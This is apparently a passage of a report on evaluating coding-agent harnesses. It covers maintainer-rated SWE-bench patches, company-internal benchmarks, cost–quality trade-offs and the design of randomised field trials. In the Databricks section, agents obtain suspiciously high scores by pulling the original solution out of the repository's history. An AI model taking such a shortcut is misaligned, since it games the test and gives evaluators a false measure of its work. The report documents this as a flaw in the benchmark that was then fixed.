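In March 2026, METR published a study of whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects they are meant to fix. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all widely used Python projects. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and all but 31 had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given patch.

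Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divides the agents' results by this baseline, so an agent whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

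The 68% baseline is uncertain too. It comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse.

Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches hardly rose, but many more of the failures involved only code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models of the time.

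The maintainers didn't penalize patches for missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. All the patches came from one harness, though, so the study can't show how much a different one would have helped.

More recent models still show a gap. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks and gives each configuration two scores, one for working code and a stricter one for code that also fits the project. Claude Fable 5.1 in mini-SWE-agent scores 57.9% on the first and 34.7% on the second. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that over 20 open-source developers built to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how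 buyers measure quality.

These results affect the quality axis of a cost–quality frontier. If *Q*(*h*) is a harness's pass rate and *m*(*h*) is the share of its passing patches that a maintainer would merge, the share of tasks that end in a merged patch is

*Q*(*h*) · *m*(*h*).

If *m* is 50% for every harness, all the quality scores fall by half. The same harnesses stay on the frontier, but each extra success costs twice as much. In the invented example with harnesses A to E, moving from C to E would cost $30 per additional merged patch instead of $15.

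If *m* differs between harnesses, the frontier can change. Harness C dominated D because it was cheaper and passed 66% of tasks to D's 64%. If maintainers would merge 50% of C's passing patches and 52% of D's, D produces slightly more patches that they would merge, and C no longer dominates it. Such a difference is plausible because harnesses give models different style instructions and different information about existing code. Ma and colleagues' memory experiment, for example, changed how much code the agent duplicated but barely changed its pass rate. An evaluator who can't have every patch reviewed could ask maintainers to judge a random sample from each harness without telling them which harness produced each patch.

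### Real sessions are longer

Park and colleagues compared their own trials on coding and terminal benchmarks with two public collections of real Claude Code and Codex sessions. The real sessions averaged 84 steps in TraceLab (4,265 sessions) and 87 in FreeInference (14,036 sessions), while the trials averaged between 8 and 72, depending on the model and the benchmark. Measured in tokens, the real sessions were at least 1.6 times as long as the trials, and often two to three times as long or more.

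A longer session doesn't necessarily contain a harder task, because people often give an agent one request after another without starting a new session. That habit also affects costs. Park and colleagues traced which earlier steps each model call depended on, and estimated that giving each separate piece of work its own context would cut costs by 2% in their shortest benchmark trials and 30% in their longest. A short benchmark would therefore reveal little of the advantage of a harness that separates unrelated requests well. These collections can't show which harness is cheaper in daily use, because users chose their own tools and used them for different work.

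### Tasks rebuilt from user sessions

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the 200 tasks in *DuMateBench* from sessions on DuMate, an agent product from the Chinese company Baidu. For each task, they chose one request from a longer session, restored the files to their state at that moment, and combined the user's messages about the request into one instruction. Most of the tasks mix several kinds of work, such as finding information online and then writing a report. They deliberately made the environment imperfect, so software the agent needs may be missing, the network sometimes fails, and old or irrelevant files remain in the folder.

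The experiment tested each of five harnesses with each of four models. Fixed checks make up 30% of the score, and a language model's rating of the finished files makes up the rest. The table shows scores out of 100 and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per task in millions.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 81.5 (0.88) | 85.5 (1.56) | 80.5 (2.25) | 83.5 (1.77) |
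| Hermes | 80.4 (0.37) | 81.8 (0.77) | 75.3 (1.08) | 82.2 (1.18) |
| Claude Code | 78.3 (0.29) | 81.4 (0.35) | 66.7 (4.60) | 80.5 (3.07) |
| OpenCode | 69.1 (0.27) | 79.8 (0.78) | 77.6 (1.20) | 80.2 (1.04) |
| OpenClaw | 78.0 (0.49) | 58.2 (0.82) | 72.5 (0.92) | 78.9 (1.24) |

Splitting the variance of these scores as before gives 5.4 for the model, 13.2 for the harness and 21.5 for the interaction. Much of the harness and interaction variance comes from OpenClaw's poor result with Opus 4.8. Without OpenClaw, the three figures are 8.8, 6.3 and 7.8. OpenClaw has the lowest average of the five harnesses, but it ranks third without Opus, ahead of Claude Code and OpenCode. Its trials with Opus averaged 300 seconds, the shortest of any harness on that model, so the agent may have been stopping too early. In Harness-Bench, which also draws on user logs but scores results without a language model,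 Yao and colleagues found OpenClaw level with Claude Code on average score and cheaper than any other harness.

The pairing of harness and model affects token use even more than it affects quality. Claude Code used the fewest tokens of any harness with Opus 4.8 and the most with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Someone who switched it from Opus 4.8 to GLM-5.2 would use 13 times as many tokens, although GLM's tokens may be much cheaper.

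DuMate came first with all four models, leading the next harness by 1.0 to 3.7 points. If scores varied between reruns as much as Qian and colleagues found on their tasks, the difference between two harnesses would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the smaller leads could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for DuMate coming first with all four models. DuMate also came first with three of the four models when only the fixed checks were counted, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on the language model's ratings.

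The result needs independent confirmation, because several of the researchers work at Baidu and all the tasks come from users of DuMate, its own product. Baidu's developers had presumably spent a long time tuning DuMate for this kind of request. The same concern applies to a second experiment, which added misleading files, such as outdated copies, to the folders. With Opus 4.8 and the largest number of such files, DuMate lost 1.7 points, OpenClaw 9.5, OpenCode 10.5, Claude Code 18.5 and Hermes 20.1. Hermes and Claude Code had scored higher than OpenCode in the original folders but scored lower after the files were added. The harness that scores best in a tidy folder may therefore be the wrong choice for someone with disorganized files.

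The requests come from real users, but the agent works on each one for up to 30 minutes without their help. It can't ask questions, and nobody can correct it partway through.

### Benchmarks from a company's own code

A company can build a private benchmark from changes its programmers have already made. It removes a change, asks an agent to make it again and runs the tests that came with the original. This avoids most contamination, and the tasks resemble the company's own work.

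Databricks, a data and AI company, tested coding agents on its own codebase and published the results on 8 July 2026 (date from *Databricks’ Internal Coding Benchmark*, 2026). Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe the company's work in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*. They built the tasks from recent changes that were written by people, had good tests and affected only a few parts of the code. They checked every task by hand and rewrote some tests that would have rejected valid alternative solutions. Some scores in early trials looked too good, and Databricks found from the logs that agents could recover the original change from the repository's history. It then cut off access to that history.

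Gaba and colleagues ran the same models at the same effort in Pi and in the vendors' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Quality stayed about the same, but the vendors' harnesses cost more than twice as much in some cases. Pi sent about a third as much context per turn. In the company's charts, as reported by The Decoder, Claude Code cost 2.08 times as much as Pi with Claude Opus 4.8, and the pass rates were 85% and 87%. The charts also show that with GPT-5.5, Codex used 1,235,000 tokens and Pi used 665,000.

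The article's text doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how large a difference in quality the test could have missed. Suppose Claude Code had the higher pass rate and its 2-point lead is real. If a task costs $1 in Pi, it costs $2.08 in Claude Code, and each additional solved task costs $54. That could still be worth paying for a change that would otherwise take an engineer an hour.

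Databricks has a commercial interest in its finding that no single vendor's tools are best for everything. The article promotes two products that the finding helps to sell, Omnigent, which is for switching between models and harnesses, and Unity AI Gateway, which recorded the engineers' use of agents. But Databricks also pays for its own engineers' agents, so it has a reason to get the answer right, and its result agrees with the independent experiments that found larger differences in cost than in quality.

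As in Starace's study, cheaper tokens didn't always mean a cheaper model. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet solved 81% of the tasks at $2.09 each, while Opus solved 87% at $1.94 each.

The tie Databricks found between harnesses may hold only for strong models, or only for a harness as good as Pi. In micjm's reanalysis of Ramp's results, some weaker models scored lower in the generic harness.

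*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that matches developers' requests to the company's coding assistant with the code changes that followed, then keeps the requests that reliable tests can grade. The resulting benchmark, Harvest, had 132 verified requests. Most are in Hack, a language that public benchmarks rarely include, and bug fixes are a smaller share than new features or refactoring. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. A richer harness raised the solve rate more than a change of model did, according to *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter that appears to describe this study. That differs from Databricks' result, perhaps because a model needs special tools to navigate Meta's very large shared codebase.

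Company benchmarks leave out a lot of daily work. Databricks uses only code changes that have good tests, and Meta drops requests for explanations, documentation or visual changes because tests can't grade them. Meta's tasks come from daily use, but only from conversations in which the developer wrote a single message. Many companies have no need to compare harnesses. Fullscript, a healthcare company, tested three Claude models on 36 of its own tasks, all in Claude Code, so its results can help it choose a model but don't compare harnesses.

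### One service, built ten times

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain tested whether extra specifications and checks make an agent more reliable. The agent had to build a small service that receives requests about products, passes them to an ordering system and publishes some of the results. It had a detailed description of the service in both conditions, and in one it also had formal specifications, worked examples and tools that tested its code while it worked. Jain calls these additions a "behavioral harness", but the agent ran in Codex in both conditions, so the experiment tests additions to an existing harness. An attempt succeeded only if it passed all of a separate set of 178 acceptance tests.

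With GPT-6 Sol at low effort, all ten attempts succeeded both with and without the additions, but the additions raised the average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and the time from about 7 minutes to 20. With the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, they raised successes from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. If the additions had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

Luna's failed attempts were mostly close, passing at least 144 of the 178 tests, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary written by an AI agent. The mistakes included returning the wrong error code after a timeout and misnaming a setting that held a password-like key. Precise specifications and immediate tests are well suited to catching such errors.

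On these figures, Luna with the additions matched Sol without them, at ten successes in ten attempts, and cost a third less, at $0.27 per attempt. But with so few attempts, either model's true success rate could be as low as about 74%. Retrying Luna without the additions might also be cheaper than adding them. At a 30% success rate, it would need 3.3 attempts on average, which would cost less than $0.27 if each attempt cost under 8 cents. If Luna used about as many tokens as Sol, an attempt would cost roughly 2 to 4 cents, judging by the prices that Park and colleagues paid for Luna and the later GPT-6.1 Sol. Retrying works only if the acceptance tests are available to identify the successful attempt.

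The dollar figures exclude the one-time cost of writing the specifications, which could exceed the token bill for someone building only one such service. Jain founded Specmatic, which makes tools for testing software against specifications, but he reports that the additions did not help Sol. The experiment covers one new service with an unusually thorough description, so it provides little evidence about changing an old codebase from a vague request.

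### Building whole applications

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of harnesses for building complete applications over several hours. The most elaborate had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator operated the finished application in a browser and reported faults. The generator and evaluator agreed in advance on what each stage had to achieve, with 27 criteria for one stage.

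The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, both alone and in this harness, to build a program for making simple video games. According to a summary by Nextpoint, a software company, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' program had more features and produced a game the engineer could play, though some faults remained.

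The comparison covers two attempts, and the engineer who built the harness judged both. The three agents also had a far more ambitious specification and 22 times the budget. For $200, somebody could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program, or had it try to fix the controls. The account includes neither alternative, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work among three agents. Anthropic also earns money from the tokens such a harness uses.

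The account is more informative about how the harness changed with each new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it believed was its context limit, so an earlier harness regularly started a new session with written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end. Building a music program with this simpler harness took about four hours and $124, and the evaluator still found features that were displayed but didn't work, such as a record button that recorded nothing.

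The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do the task reliably alone. Jain's results with Sol and Luna fit this view. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the program, so the evaluator also had to be improved.

Other companies have described larger projects. CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026) describes how three OpenAI engineers, later seven, used Codex to build a product with over a million lines of code in five months. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, reports that agents built a version of the Redis database that used 87% less memory, and says that better models can't make up for a weak harness. Datadog's "harness" includes the tests and simulations that check the software, so its claim is partly about testing. These projects show that agents can contribute to large systems when experienced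 engineers set up the work, but neither had a second team using a different harness, so the harness's contribution is unknown.

### What a field trial would need

A convincing test of harnesses in daily use would assign them to developers at random, keep the model and its settings the same, and follow the work for several weeks. Randomisation matters because developers otherwise choose their own. If the most experienced programmers prefer Pi, for example, Pi will seem to produce better code even if it makes no difference.

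METR's earlier trial of AI tools is a useful model for comparing harnesses. In 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI and found that AI slowed the developers down. A harness trial could randomly assign each task to one of two harnesses. Companies already use randomised A/B tests to evaluate coding assistants, but Jha and colleagues note that these tests take weeks to give a significant result and may make the product worse for some users while they run.

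The main outcome should be the full cost of a change that the company keeps:

cost = tokens + hourly wage × (supervision time + review time + rework time)

Rework means later repairs to the same code, so the trial has to continue for some weeks after the last task. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a harness that saves $1 in tokens per task loses that advantage if each task needs 36 more seconds of the developer's attention. An unattended benchmark would not measure that extra time. Tasks that developers abandon, or finish in the other harness, should still count towards the harness to which they were assigned. Reviewers can judge the code without knowing its source, as METR's maintainers did, even though the developers will know which harness they are using.

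The number of tasks required depends on how much working times vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time per task and δ is the difference to detect on the same scale, each harness needs about

*n* ≈ 2 · (2.8σ/δ)²

tasks. With an assumed σ of 0.8, detecting a 10% difference in time takes about 1,100 tasks per harness. Fifty developers who each finish ten tasks a week would need between four and five weeks. A 20% difference would take only about 300 tasks per harness.

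This calculation assumes that each task is randomly assigned to a harness. Developers would then switch often, which makes it hard to learn either harness or benefit from its memory. Both harnesses would also work on the same code, so a poor change from one could slow down a later task in the other. Assigning each developer to one harness for the whole trial would avoid some of these problems but require many more people. If differences between developers account for 20% of the variation in time, detecting the same 10% difference would take nearly 500 developers instead of 50.

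As a compromise, each developer could use one harness for a few weeks and then the other, in random order. This compares each developer with themselves and gives notes and habits time to build up with both harnesses. Researchers should analyse the first days of each period separately, since people are slower with an unfamiliar tool. Assigning harnesses to whole teams that work on separate codebases would also keep one harness's mistakes from affecting the other's results.
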